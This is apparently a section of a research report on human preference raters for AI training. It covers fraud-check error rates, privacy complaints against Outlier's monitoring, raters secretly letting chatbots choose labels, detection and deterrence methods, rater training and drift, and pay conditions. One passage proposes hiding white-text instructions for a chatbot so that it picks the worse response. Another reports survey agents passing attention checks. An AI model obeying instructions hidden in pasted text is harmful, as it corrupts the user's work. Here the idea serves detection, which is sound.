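
### How many honest raters a check flags

Fraud checks are usually described by their sensitivity, the share of fraudulent accounts they flag, and their false-positive rate, the share of honest accounts they flag by mistake. The chance that a flagged account is fraudulent also depends on how common fraud is. Suppose a vendor has 10,000 accounts, 2% of them fraudulent, and a check with 95% sensitivity and a 3% false-positive rate. The check would flag 190 of the 200 fraudulent accounts and 294 of the 9,800 honest ones, so about 39% of the flagged accounts would be fraudulent.

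| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Honest | 294 | 9,506 | 9,800 |

The check finds nearly all the frauds, but honest people make up 61% of those it flags:

$$P(\text{fraud} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.02 \times 0.95}{0.02 \times 0.95 + 0.98 \times 0.03} \approx 0.39$$

On a project where 30% of accounts are fraudulent, about 93% of the accounts flagged by the same check would be fraudulent. A vendor that tunes its rules on a project with many spammers and then applies them everywhere will therefore ban many honest people on projects with fewer spammers.

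If the vendor runs the check every month and each result is independent, an honest rater has a 31% chance of at least one false flag within a year. Running a second, different check on the flagged accounts would greatly reduce false flags. With the same error rates, about 180 frauds and 9 honest raters would remain flagged. The improvement will be smaller if both checks react to the same thing, such as two people in a household rating on one laptop.

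Scale AI has banned contractors by mistake. Business Insider discovered in June 2025 that the company managed client projects in public Google Docs, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. The reporters read 85 documents, which anyone with the link could open. These included lists of workers marked for "cheating" and a list of nearly 1,000 contractors who had been "mistakenly banned". Scale had also flagged thousands of users on a project for Google.

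Without the total number of accounts Scale checked, these lists don't give an error rate. In the example above, a vendor would flag 1,000 honest accounts after checking about 34,000, and 34,000 is a small number for a company of Scale's size. The lists also include only the mistakes Scale found. An honest worker who never appealed, or whose appeal failed, would still count as a cheat in the company's records.

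Banning an honest rater costs a developer or vendor fairly little, but the rater may lose a main source of income. At the $43 per worker that Zhang and colleagues spent on screening, replacing all 294 workers would cost about $13,000. 404 Media's *Amazon Turkers Who Train AI Say They're Locked Out* describes MTurk workers who were locked out of their accounts and could not withdraw money they had already earned or get the information they needed for their taxes. Scale warns in its monitoring notice that an automated detection can lead to suspension or withheld payment, and that in severe cases a single image can be enough.

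Most flags in a clean pool are false, so a flag is better treated as a reason to review the account than as proof of fraud. The vendor can immediately set aside the account's recent labels to protect the training data, and still pay for the work while a person reviews the case. Telling raters what triggered a flag lets them appeal, but it also shows fraudsters what to avoid. The man with 40 blocked accounts was stuck because Outlier had not told him what triggered the blocks.

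### The complaints against Outlier's monitoring

On October 27, 2026, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale over the tracking of workers on the Outlier platform, each on behalf of one worker, under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) puts the number of freelancers on Outlier at more than 900,000. According to Rijo's *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (2026), noyb had to file in each worker's own country because Scale has no main establishment in the EU, so no single regulator takes the lead. Two complaints went to Austria and one each to France, Italy and the Netherlands.

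First, noyb alleges that tracking software from companies including TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook ran on Outlier while people worked. According to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026), the French complaint alleges that one tool, Fullstory, logged cursor movements and keyboard input and sent data every few seconds. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the complaints allege up to 19 trackers, and that DiPLab, a research group that worked with noyb, found that the recorded data could be turned into a video replay of a whole work session.

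The second grievance is about Persona's identity checks. According to noyb, the checks are invasive and Outlier repeated them without explanation. The third is that Scale never answered workers who asked for copies of their data.

Scale rejected the allegations the next day as "unfounded and inaccurate". It told Reuters that it discloses its practices and that contributors consent to them. It said it uses the tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential information and pay people accurately. It also said that contributors switch on the screen-recording tool themselves and that it does not sell their personal data.

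The claim of consent is the weakest part of this reply. Popular AI points out that Scale states in its own monitoring notice that it does not rely on consent under the GDPR for screen monitoring. It relies on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that requires weighing the company's needs against the worker's rights. Raters may refuse monitoring, but then they can't do paid work on the projects that require it, so it is hard to call their consent freely given, as the GDPR requires.

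Scale's fraud-prevention argument is much stronger for some of the tools than for others. A face check can catch a rented account, and a recording of typing and mouse movements could in principle show that someone else has taken over an account. An advertising tracker from TikTok or LinkedIn does neither. According to Outlier's privacy policy, Scale shares personal information with social media and advertising networks for marketing, which is unrelated to verifying raters.

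noyb has asked the regulators to investigate, to consider fines and to examine how Outlier assigns tasks. By November 3, no regulator had found any wrongdoing, and noyb's announcement gave no date for a decision. A ruling against the advertising trackers alone would cost Scale almost nothing in fraud detection. A ruling against repeated face checks would take away one of the few defenses that work against rented accounts.

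## Raters who use language models to do the work

The real owner of an account can pass every identity check, then paste two responses into a chatbot and click whichever one it picks. The label then records the chatbot's preference, although the developer paid for a person's. The developer could have bought the chatbot's preference directly, probably for less, a point that *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) makes about crowdwork in general.

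### What hidden chatbot labels do to the data

Suppose people prefer the longer of two answers a share *h* of the time, a chatbot prefers it a share *c* of the time, and raters secretly let the chatbot decide a share *s* of the comparisons. The measured preference for the longer answer is then

$$m = (1-s)h + sc = h + s(c-h)$$

If people choose the longer answer 60% of the time, a chatbot chooses it 80% of the time, and the chatbot decides 20% of the comparisons, the labels favor the longer answer 64% of the time. The gap between the reward model's scores for the longer and shorter answers grows by about 40%, from 0.41 to 0.58.

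Hidden chatbot labels can also reverse the measured preference. If only 45% of people prefer the longer answer and the chatbot picks it 90% of the time, the same 20% share of chatbot labels raises the measured preference for the longer answer to 54%. The reward model then scores the longer answer higher, although most people prefer the shorter one.

The usual quality checks make it harder to notice raters who use language models. Two raters who ask the same chatbot will nearly always agree, so they look reliable, just as one person's duplicate accounts would. Some of the assisted labels may also be better than the rater's own, since a chatbot would probably catch a wrong answer about ibuprofen that a hurried rater missed. The damage is greatest when the developer needs judgments only people can give, such as which of two accurate answers a worried patient finds easier to follow.

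Written work shows a similar trade-off. In Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Prolific workers summarized medical abstracts. The summaries a classifier attributed to a language model kept 40% of the abstracts' key terms, compared with 31% for the others, but they resembled one another far more than the others did.

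### How often raters do it

The first estimate of how often crowd workers use language models came from MTurk in June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release. Veselovsky and colleagues paid 44 workers a dollar each for summaries of medical abstracts. They trained a classifier on summaries that people had written for an older study and on summaries by ChatGPT, then ran it on the 46 new ones. It classified 21 (46%) as more likely than not written by ChatGPT, and 15 (33%) when the researchers required 98% certainty. With so few summaries, the two estimates' margins of error together run from 20% to 61%. A month later, the same task on Prolific gave an estimate of about a third for 168 workers, none of whom had been told not to use a chatbot.

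*A Penny for Your Prompts* ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy in summer 2025 and counted anyone who seemed to have used a language model for at least one written answer. On Prolific, it counted four of 50 participants (8%), but two other Prolific groups of 50 had only one suspected user in total. On MTurk, it counted 84% of participants, but about 41% of participants there had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have belonged to one operation.

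These studies all inferred chatbot use from clues, but Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) observed it directly in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They recruited 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly and shared both their chat histories and their Prolific records. A language model then checked whether ChatGPT had supplied part of the answer in each exchange that overlapped with a Prolific task. On 100 submissions, the model's judgments agreed with a human's with a kappa of 0.76.

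Workers used ChatGPT to help with 7,100 of 712,930 submissions (1.00%), with no upward trend between December 2022 and February 2026. Although 68% of the workers did so at least once, 21 of them (5%) accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Without those 21, the rate would have been 0.4%.

The studies' results differ partly because they counted different things. The average worker in Sehgal and colleagues' data made about 1,750 submissions and used ChatGPT on about 17 of them, so the same behavior comes to 68% when counted by worker and 1% when counted by submission. The tasks also differed. Summarizing a medical abstract is tedious work that a chatbot does easily, so workers have more reason to cheat on it than on most Prolific studies.

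The 1% estimate could be too low because it covers only ChatGPT, and about three-quarters of the workers used another AI service more than once a month. Only 767 of 2,884 eligible people had originally agreed to share their chat histories, and those who cheated most had the most reason to refuse. The estimate could also be too high, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT weekly, compared with about 63% of Prolific workers in a separate survey.

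That survey also asked workers about cheating, and 11% of those asked directly admitted having used AI on a Prolific study. Others saw a list of statements and reported only how many were true of them. Some of the lists included the admission and some didn't, and the difference in average counts put the rate at 14% without revealing who had used AI. Both figures are far below the 68% in the chat histories, partly because the surveyed workers included people who rarely use chatbots, and perhaps also because people forget or deny using AI.

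Language model use in preference labeling probably falls somewhere between the levels found for the surveys and the summaries. Sehgal and colleagues found assistance more common in longer and better-paid submissions, a description that fits projects that ask for written explanations. One rater's use of a chatbot also affects more of the data when a few people do most of the labeling. About 15 MTurk workers in Anthropic's select group produced over 80% of its weekly comparisons, so a chatbot doing the work of one of them would have decided, on average, more than 5% of the labels.

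### The dispute over autonomous agents

Language models can also complete a task without a person answering anything. In a 2025 paper, the political scientist Sean Westwood described an AI agent that filled in surveys and passed 99.8% of attention checks. He called such agents a potential existential threat to online surveys. Moss repeats the 99.8% figure in *AI and the Future of Survey Fraud*. In a follow-up, Westwood and Samuel Frederick estimated how a 4.4% rate of AI assistance could distort a survey's results.

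Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, objected that this work mixed up three things: people who consult a chatbot, agents that complete a survey after a person gives them the link, and agents that run accounts on a platform by themselves. Westwood had demonstrated the second. An agent of the third kind would also have to build a credible account history while the platform watched for anomalies. They complained that Westwood had withheld the code and that the follow-up gave no survey questions or sampling method. They aren't neutral, since one of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply in May 2026.

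In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) looked for AI agents among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. They detected them in 11–16% of MTurk responses and in at most 1% of responses elsewhere. The MTurk cases looked more like scripted bots than language models because their answers were poor, whereas chatbots given the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure.

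The result depends on a detector that Prolific built. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the detector caught all 125 agent runs in a pilot and flagged none of 124 humans. Westwood declined an invitation to join the study, saying that Prolific has a financial stake and that outsiders cannot test the detector.

A rival study, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, found that between 6% and 41% of participants on seven platforms failed its AI tests, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Some of that gap may come from carelessness, since people at home could fail a test they would pass under supervision. On Prolific, at least, the observed chat histories support Rothschild's position, since 1% is less than a quarter of 4.4%. But none of these studies covers a managed vendor, where most paid preference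 labeling now happens.

### What each signal can catch

Most detection methods look for suspicious text, but a rater who clicks "A is better" writes none. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, 52.6% of assisted submissions involved bounded answers, such as a choice, a rating or a number. Prolific's language-model detector, released in May 2025, screens only open-ended answers.

In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) had Prolific participants predict missing clauses in contracts and ran a text detector over the 456 comments that participants left. The detector classified all the comments as human, but the study's data were multiple-choice answers, which a text detector can't assess.

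Pasting is the best signal of language model use when raters write their answers. *A Penny for Your Prompts* flagged people who copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere, and people who pasted something for every written question. One participant's pasted text included "Ask ChatGPT", a label from ChatGPT's interface. The participant deleted it before submitting. Preference raters have no answer to paste back, but they still have to get the two responses into the chatbot, and copying them leaves a trace. However, honest raters also leave a trace when they copy a claim about ibuprofen into a search engine, and copy logs miss raters who photograph the screen with a phone.

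A keystroke log can show that text appeared without being typed. *Penny* reports tests from February 2026 in which Claude's browser agent filled in text boxes without producing any keyboard events, although its mouse movements registered. The log shows nothing unusual if a rater retypes a chatbot's answer, and it doesn't help when raters only click one of two boxes, since that involves no typing.

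**Tab switching.** In one study of 199 participants, the 46 suspected of using a chatbot left the survey page more often than the others. Flagging everyone who left at least as many times as there were written questions classified 80% of participants correctly, but flagging nobody would have classified 77% correctly. Good preference raters also leave the page to check facts.

Raters who use language models may not work unusually fast. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers who collect written answers from crowdworkers. Of the 44 who had seen language-model use in their data, 28 gave unusually fast work as a sign. But the suspected users in *A Penny for Your Prompts* took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, though that difference could be due to chance. A minimum completion time catches raters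 who click at random, but someone who consults a chatbot may take long enough to look diligent.

General-purpose classifiers for detecting AI-written text are unreliable on short texts. GPTZero, a commercial detector, caught only six of ten summaries that Veselovsky and colleagues had generated with ChatGPT. Their own classifier was 99% accurate, but they had trained it on summaries for the same task, including human ones from before ChatGPT. A developer would need similar training data for each project and each new chatbot.

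In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, human readers were fairly good at judging who used AI. Copying, pasting or a confession supported 80% of their suspicions. Most of the people they wrongly suspected were Prolific participants, few of whom were using a chatbot. Asking directly worked less well, since all 150 Prolific participants denied using AI, including those the researchers suspected.

**Hidden instructions.** A researcher can hide instructions for a chatbot in white text on a white background, where the participant won't see them. *A Penny for Your Prompts* recommends considering this but does not test it. For preference labels, the hidden text could tell the chatbot to choose the left-hand response on items where that response is clearly worse, so that even a click would be evidence of chatbot use. This fails if the rater uses a screenshot or if the chatbot ignores instructions in pasted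 text.

*The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026) compared online participants with lab subjects and AI agents. Arbel and Hoffman report that 98% of Prolific participants passed one video attention check, but only 17% of agent runs did. The check separates people from agents, but it does not stop a person from watching the video and then asking a chatbot which response is better.

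**Similarity to a chatbot's choices.** A developer can give the same comparisons to popular chatbots and look for raters who match one of them unusually often. Suppose honest raters match a chatbot on 73% of comparisons, and raters who always ask it match on 95% rather than 100% because it may answer differently when asked again. Flagging anyone who matches on at least 45 of 50 comparisons would catch 96% of the raters who always ask and only about 0.3% of honest raters.

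A rater who asks a chatbot about one comparison in five would match its choices on 77% of comparisons and have only a 2% chance of being caught. Occasional use seems to be typical, since only 13.5% of the workers in Sehgal and colleagues' study had assistance on at least 2% of their submissions. The test works best on comparisons where supervised raters and chatbots tend to disagree, but honest people who share the chatbot's taste will also fail it, and dropping them would bias the data away from the chatbot's preferences.

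Requiring written explanations gives reviewers some text to examine, but a rater could use a chatbot to write a fluent justification for a random choice. Suspected chatbot users in *A Penny for Your Prompts* answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly only 67% of the time, compared with 91% for others, although the leading chatbots got it right. The researchers think that some people used a chatbot for the writing and clicked through the rest carelessly.

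### Attempts at prevention

Veselovsky and colleagues tested two deterrents on 720 Prolific workers doing the summary task. Some workers got a direct request not to use language models, and others got an indirect one, to summarize "in your own words". Some saw the abstract as an image, which they could not copy, and others could not copy or paste at all. The table gives the estimated share of summaries written with a language model.

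| | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Each group had about 80 people, so small differences between groups mean little. Combining a direct request with an obstacle cut the rate of language model use by a little over 40%, while the indirect request made no clear difference. Among summaries that the classifier judged to be human-written, the direct request also reduced the number of key terms people kept, presumably because some people who would otherwise have used a chatbot wrote poorer summaries themselves.

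A ban on copying and pasting worked less well on MTurk. *A Penny for Your Prompts* tried it on 51 workers, and 29% of them gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question or "traffic jam" to one about data policy. Another 14% sent no keystroke data, which suggests that they had switched off the code enforcing the ban. The researchers estimated that at least 27% had still used a language model. The ban reduced chatbot use, but many of these workers apparently would not have done the task properly anyway. It also removed the researchers' best way of catching those who still used a chatbot.

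Asking raters not to use AI seems worthwhile, since it costs nothing. On Prolific, the number of suspected AI users fell from four in 50 to none when participants had to agree to work without AI, though this could be chance. The page asking for that agreement also stopped Claude's browser agent in all 30 attempts. Perplexity's agent finished the survey in seven of 30, each time choosing the option that said it could not guarantee it would avoid AI. Gemini's agent had already declined the version without the page. Someone determined to cheat could still instruct an agent to lie.

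Workers risk little by ignoring requests not to use AI. Clients on Prolific paid for 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found, including all 60 where the instructions had explicitly banned AI and the client had made a payment decision. The researchers recommend judging workers on their record across many studies, because a few people were responsible for most of the AI-assisted work.

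### The OpenAI contractors

In September 2026, Cox reported that contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI. Two of the three contractors Cox interviewed said colleagues had been dismissed or removed for this. One said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Neither Cox nor the contractors gave a total, so the rate is unknown. Two of the three worked for Mercor, which said its contracts strictly prohibit language models and that it removes anyone it confirms has used one.

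Other contractors were responsible for catching raters who used language models. Under their guidelines, they looked for repeated words, punctuation typical of chatbots, such as too many em dashes, and very fast work, and judged the overall pattern instead of a single clue. They were not allowed to use GPTZero or any other detector, because "they are not reliable". They also had to avoid Grammarly and AI translation in their own feedback, a rule that affects people working in a second language most. In Slack channels, contractors posted examples and asked one another whether they were AI, and one contractor said the answer was usually yes.

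One former contractor admitted using AI and shared what they said was their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. They objected mainly to the implication that they were a bad worker, saying they had "just needed a little boost" in a job that gave them no joy. Nobody in Cox's report claims to have been wrongly accused, but such a claim would be hard to press. Reviewers were not to tell raters why they were suspected, because that would make AI use easier to hide, so an honest rater flagged for writing quickly or using em dashes would not know what to rebut.

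The effect on OpenAI's models is also unclear. Cox raised the possibility of model collapse, in which models deteriorate after training on AI-generated text. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) notes that the reporting does not show this happening at OpenAI. When the contractors' work is used to train a reward model, the more direct risk is the shift in measured preferences described above.

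The reviewers look for signs in contractors' writing and speed, so they would miss someone who let a chatbot choose the better response and then slowly wrote a comment by hand. They would also have missed a fourth contractor, who had rated responses for several AI companies and told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer. Hidden gold labels would quickly expose that contractor, but they are much less useful against someone whose chatbot picks the right answers.

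## Training raters and keeping them over a long program

An honest, attentive rater who uses no chatbot can still apply the wrong standard, as Scale's raters did in 2019 when they rewarded copied sentences. OpenAI put much more effort into teaching raters in its next summarization project, and Stiennon and colleagues describe the process in enough detail for another team to repeat it.

### How OpenAI taught its raters in 2020

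The researchers started by comparing many summaries themselves. They hired a few raters to do the same task and discussed the cases where they disagreed, and only then wrote instructions for a larger group. The instructions for Reddit posts included an example comparison with its label and a table translating the site's slang. The researchers also compiled answers to questions the first few raters often asked.

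New raters began with paid practice on a shared set of comparisons. On some of these, they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The reason is probably more useful than the choice itself. A rater who picks a warm but wrong answer about ibuprofen and hears only that the other answer was better learns about only that pair. If the researchers also explain that false reassurance about a drug outweighs a pleasant tone, the rater can apply that to the next medical question.

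In the main work, raters wrote down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the original post. Someone who has read the post can fill in whatever a vague summary leaves out, so writing first exposed ambiguities that raters might otherwise have missed. They then compared the two summaries on a nine-point scale. Writing interpretations took time, but OpenAI paid by the hour, so careful raters did not earn less.

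Most comparisons went to only one rater, but 10–20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could calculate how often raters agreed and show them where they differed. Stiennon and colleagues call the agreement figures "crude measures of quality", and a figure based on one week's shared items would depend on luck as much as the score on a short screening test. But even a single disagreement is immediately useful, because two people can discuss it.

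Much of that discussion was among the raters themselves, in a shared chat room where the researchers also answered questions. The researchers held office hours and occasionally had one-on-one video calls with raters about points of disagreement.

The researchers agreed with one another on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed, which suggests that discussion helps. But people who have just discussed a pair of summaries will naturally give it the same verdict, so this figure is weak evidence of how often they would agree on a new pair. To find out whether calibration carries over, a developer would have to measure agreement on fresh comparisons before and after a month of discussions.

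In *I Work in Hollywood. Everyone Who Used to Make TV Is Now Secretly Training AI*, the screenwriter Ruth Fowler describes onboarding with some of the same parts for a large vendor project in 2026. She had a rule book, which she calls a "bible", and a Zoom room where five people she could not see spent all day helping confused newcomers. Her first task was to read a conversation with a chatbot, grade the response from 1 to 5 and justify the grade. A help room can serve far more people than one-on-one calls, but five helpers may decide the same case differently, and only the people in the room hear the answer. A written list of decisions, like OpenAI's answers to common questions, avoids both problems.

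### Why agreement rose in the BeaverTails project

Agreement can rise over a project for reasons other than raters learning. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the larger increases in agreement on record. The Peking University team wanted a safety label for each of a model's answers to provocative questions, plus separate rankings of the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. Its vendor, AIJet Data, assembled 70 full-time raters from a pool of about 200. All 70 had matched the researchers' answers on at least 90% of a test.

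The contract also set a 90% standard for the work itself. AIJet's reviewers checked every batch, then the researchers sampled at least 10% of it and accepted it only if they agreed with at least 90% of the sample. Two researchers had to inspect a batch before it could be rejected. The researchers rejected every batch in the first two weeks, and AIJet urgently asked for face-to-face meetings. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%.

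The selected raters had already scored 90% on the entry test, so the test evidently didn't measure what was hard about the job. At first, raters decided whether an answer was safe and ranked the answers in a single pass. A safe answer always had to rank above an unsafe one, so a wrong safety label made the ranking wrong too. Raters and researchers disagreed about whether a factual error made an answer harmful, and about how a model should handle subjects such as gun control.

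The researchers rewrote the task so that raters checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, one at a time, then ranked the answers in a separate stage with the safety labels attached. The written guidelines used examples to show when a false statement counted as unsafe. A false account of what happened on January 6 was "safe", because nobody's safety depended on it, but telling someone that 4,000 mg of salt was safe to eat was "unsafe". Under this rule, raters would have had to mark the reassuring answer about ibuprofen as unsafe.

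Ji and colleagues credit the two-stage task with an increase of about 15% in agreement. Agreement rose by roughly 25 points in total, so the new task explains more than half of the rise if they mean 15 percentage points, or about ten points if they mean 15% of the starting figure. The rest could have come from raters learning, from AIJet's reviewers learning what the researchers would accept, or from weak raters leaving. Departures alone can raise the average considerably. For example, if seven raters agree with the researchers 70% of the time and three agree 50% of the time, dropping the three raises the team's average from 64% to 70%. The paper doesn't give the number of raters who left.

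A developer can separate the effects of learning, rewritten rules and turnover by setting aside a few hundred items at the start. Having the same raters label new items under the old rules measures learning, and having them label similar items under the new rules measures the effect of the rewrite. The developer should calculate both figures only for raters who stayed throughout.

It is also unclear whether the preference rankings ever reached 90%. In the larger of the two datasets, about three raters judged each item, and they agreed on 82% of safety labels but 62% of helpfulness preferences and 61% of harmlessness preferences. Two raters who each match the researchers on 90% of the same two-way comparisons must agree with each other on at least 80%, so 62% is too low for raters who met that standard. The 88–92% probably reflects mostly the safety labels, or work that AIJet's reviewers had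 already corrected. Splitting a vague judgment into yes-or-no questions made the safety labels more consistent, but choosing the more helpful of two answers stayed about as hard.

The two weeks of rejected work cost roughly $39,000 to $51,000 in wages if all 70 raters were already working eight-hour days. Ji and colleagues put the raters' average pay at $7.02 to $9.09 an hour, against a minimum wage of $3.55 in Beijing. The researchers had agreed to pay above the market rate. They deliberately did not require 100% agreement because they thought it would be unrealistic, uneconomic for the vendor and likely to build more of their own biases into the data.

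### Telling drift from a better model

Even after raters have learned a standard, the criteria they apply can gradually change, which is called rater drift. Stiennon and colleagues say this can happen because new raters join with different habits or because existing raters change as they do more of the task. OpenAI trained each new reward model on all the labels collected so far, so if raters had begun to favor longer summaries halfway through, the model would have learned a blend of the old and new standards.

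Rater drift is easy to confuse with model progress because the models being compared are also changing. To control for this, OpenAI included comparisons in most batches between a summary from its supervised baseline, which was trained on human-written summaries but not on preferences, and the summary a Reddit user had written. Neither source was supposed to improve over time, so a change in how often raters preferred the baseline would point to a change in the raters.

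Suppose raters prefer the newest model's summary to the human one 60% of the time in week 1, and prefer a later model's summary to the human one 70% of the time in week 10.

| | Week 1 | Week 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Newest model preferred to the human summary | 60% | 70% |
| Baseline preferred to the human summary, if raters have not changed | 40% | 40% |
| Baseline preferred to the human summary, if raters have drifted | 40% | 50% |

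If the baseline stays at 40%, the newest model has improved. If it rises to 50%, raters have become more favorable to model-written text in general, and converting the percentages to reward-model scores shows by how much. The newest model's lead over the human summary grew by 0.44, from 0.41 to 0.85, while the baseline's score relative to the human summary rose by 0.41. If the raters' new taste favored both models equally, almost all of the newest model's apparent progress was drift in the raters' judgments.

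The raters' preference in OpenAI's control comparisons stayed about constant, within noise. This is more reassuring if each batch contained many control comparisons. With 200 in each of two batches, a shift from 40% to 50% is only just distinguishable from chance, and detecting a five-point shift would take about 800 in each. OpenAI could probably include many, because the control labels also trained the reward model. About a third of its final dataset compares a supervised model's summary with a human one.

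The baseline changed somewhat, however, because OpenAI trained several generations of supervised model during the project and collected comparisons against each. The rate would therefore be strictly comparable only within one generation. The control also detects only drift that affects the pair being compared. If the baseline's summaries and the human ones are about the same length, raters could develop a strong preference for longer text and the rate would barely change. A labeling program for a chat assistant needs several fixed pairs, for example one that differs in length, one in accuracy and one in warmth.

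When the control result changes, the developer has to find out why. If ten raters each prefer the baseline 40% of the time, and five are replaced by raters who prefer it 60% of the time, the team's average rises to 50% although nobody has changed their mind. Tracking each hiring group separately would reveal this. If the results shift among the raters who stayed, they may have become sloppier, or months of feedback may have brought their judgments closer to the researchers'. Comparing their control labels with the researchers' own would usually show which.

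Sometimes the developer changes the labeling standard on purpose. OpenAI revised the labeling instructions for InstructGPT several times as the researchers worked out what they wanted to measure. After such a revision, the control should shift, and old labels may need to be replaced or excluded.

### What an experienced rater is worth

High turnover makes a long labeling program harder to run. If 3% of raters leave each month, about 69% of the original team remains after a year. If 10% leave each month, about 28% remains, and the developer has to keep onboarding replacements.

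Experienced raters also know many small rulings that no one has written down, such as how much a wrong opening time matters in an otherwise excellent travel plan. Neither Stiennon and colleagues nor Ji and colleagues report what happened to label quality when raters left, so the value of that knowledge is hard to estimate. OpenAI's control is weak evidence that it may be modest. Careless mistakes pull a preference rate toward 50%, so if raters had grown steadily more accurate, the control's rate should have moved away from 50%, but it hardly changed. However, the control used summaries of Reddit posts, which most people can judge after a short training, and the result could well be different for medical or legal comparisons.

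A developer can measure the effect of experience by giving newcomers and veterans the same gold-labeled comparisons in the same week. It should also compare the newcomers' scores with the veterans' scores from their own first weeks. Weak raters tend to quit or be dismissed early, so the remaining veterans would outscore newcomers even if raters didn't improve with experience.

The cost of replacing a rater is easier to estimate, and it is low. In the earlier example based on Zhang and colleagues' study, screening at fair pay cost about $183 per person kept. Adding 20 hours of paid training at $20 an hour and five hours of a researcher's time at $100 an hour brings the total to about $1,100 per new rater. Paying a team of 40 for five idle hours a week each would cost about $17,000 a month, so it would have to prevent about 16 departures a month to pay for itself. A vendor that counts only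 hiring costs therefore has little reason to keep raters when there is no work, but the developer has more reason because it is harmed by inconsistent labels.

### What keeps raters

OpenAI surveyed InstructGPT's raters, and 19 people answered. All of them said the instructions were clear and that they were glad overall to have done the task. Eighteen found it enjoyable, and 17 said the pay was fair, with the other two neutral. The main complaint, from six raters, was that the work was repetitive. Respondents also said the researchers were helpful and communicative, which they appreciated.

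The survey was anonymous and voluntary, and only 19 of the roughly 40 raters answered. If none of the others thought the pay was fair, the share who did would fall from 89% to 43%. Raters who had already quit in frustration were presumably missing from the results too. Still, none of the 19 expressed regret, which suggests the job can be made agreeable for at least some people.

The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* describes very different conditions. The union and TechEquity, an advocacy group, surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15. The respondents are a broader group than preference raters, and both organizations campaign for such workers, so the figures may not be typical of the industry. The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance, and 23% had health insurance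 through their employer.

Hourly rates overstate what many of these people earn for their time. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, 26% spent more than eight, and only 30% of respondents were paid for that time. Someone who works 29 hours at $15 an hour and waits another eight unpaid earns about $11.75 an hour overall.

Some of the complaints are about conditions that can affect the labels. In the survey, 87% said their employers regularly gave them tasks for which they had not been adequately trained. A rater who has to guess what a guideline means may guess the same way every time, and the reward model will learn that guess. More than half of the workers with an estimated time per task said it was often too short for accurate work. If a careful comparison takes 15 minutes and the vendor pays for 10, a rater on $15 an hour effectively earns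 $10 an hour when checking the facts, but can earn the full rate by skipping the check.

Pay also varies enough between platforms that a good rater can earn more by leaving than by waiting for a raise. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares the median hourly rates that platforms advertise for roles open to US residents. On December 4, 2026, the best-paying platform typically offered 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. In law, medicine and finance, rates ranged from $24 at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. These are advertised rates for broad categories, so part of the gap reflects harder jobs or rarer qualifications, and a rater earns little even at a high rate if the work stops after a week.

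### Cancelled projects and pay cuts

Vendors often end projects suddenly, and the raters find out last. Katya, the former content marketer who interviewed with Mercor's AI, was delighted with her first project and said it felt like having a real job. According to 凤凰网, Mercor paused it two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. She had been counting on the money for the first and last months' rent on an apartment. Mercor later emailed her on a Sunday evening to offer another project, with 45 minutes between signing the contract and an onboarding call. She accepted and worked until she had to sleep.

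Fowler had a similar experience. Longreads (2026) quotes her as having been "hired and fired" on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor responded that it tries to give workers as much notice as possible when projects change, and other companies told her roughly the same.

A vendor often cannot control a client's decision to pause or end a project. After Mercor suffered a data breach in March 2026, Meta paused its projects there. WIRED's *Meta pauses work with Mercor after data breach* (2026) reports that the contractors on those projects could not log hours unless the work resumed. Scale lost clients after Meta bought a stake in the company, and in July 2025 it cut staff from the division that produces training data for chatbots. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment* reports that the division shrank from 16 groups to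 five. Raters who keep their jobs after such a cut may still lose the people who answered their questions.

On November 11, 2025, Mercor told thousands of contractors that Musen, a project for Meta, was ending because of "project scope changes". Business Insider reports that they soon received offers to join a similar project called Nova at $16 an hour, down from $21. *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025) describes the resulting criticism of Mercor's founders, who had recently become billionaires. Forbes spoke with five people who had worked on Musen, and contractors told it that they had been locked out of Slack.

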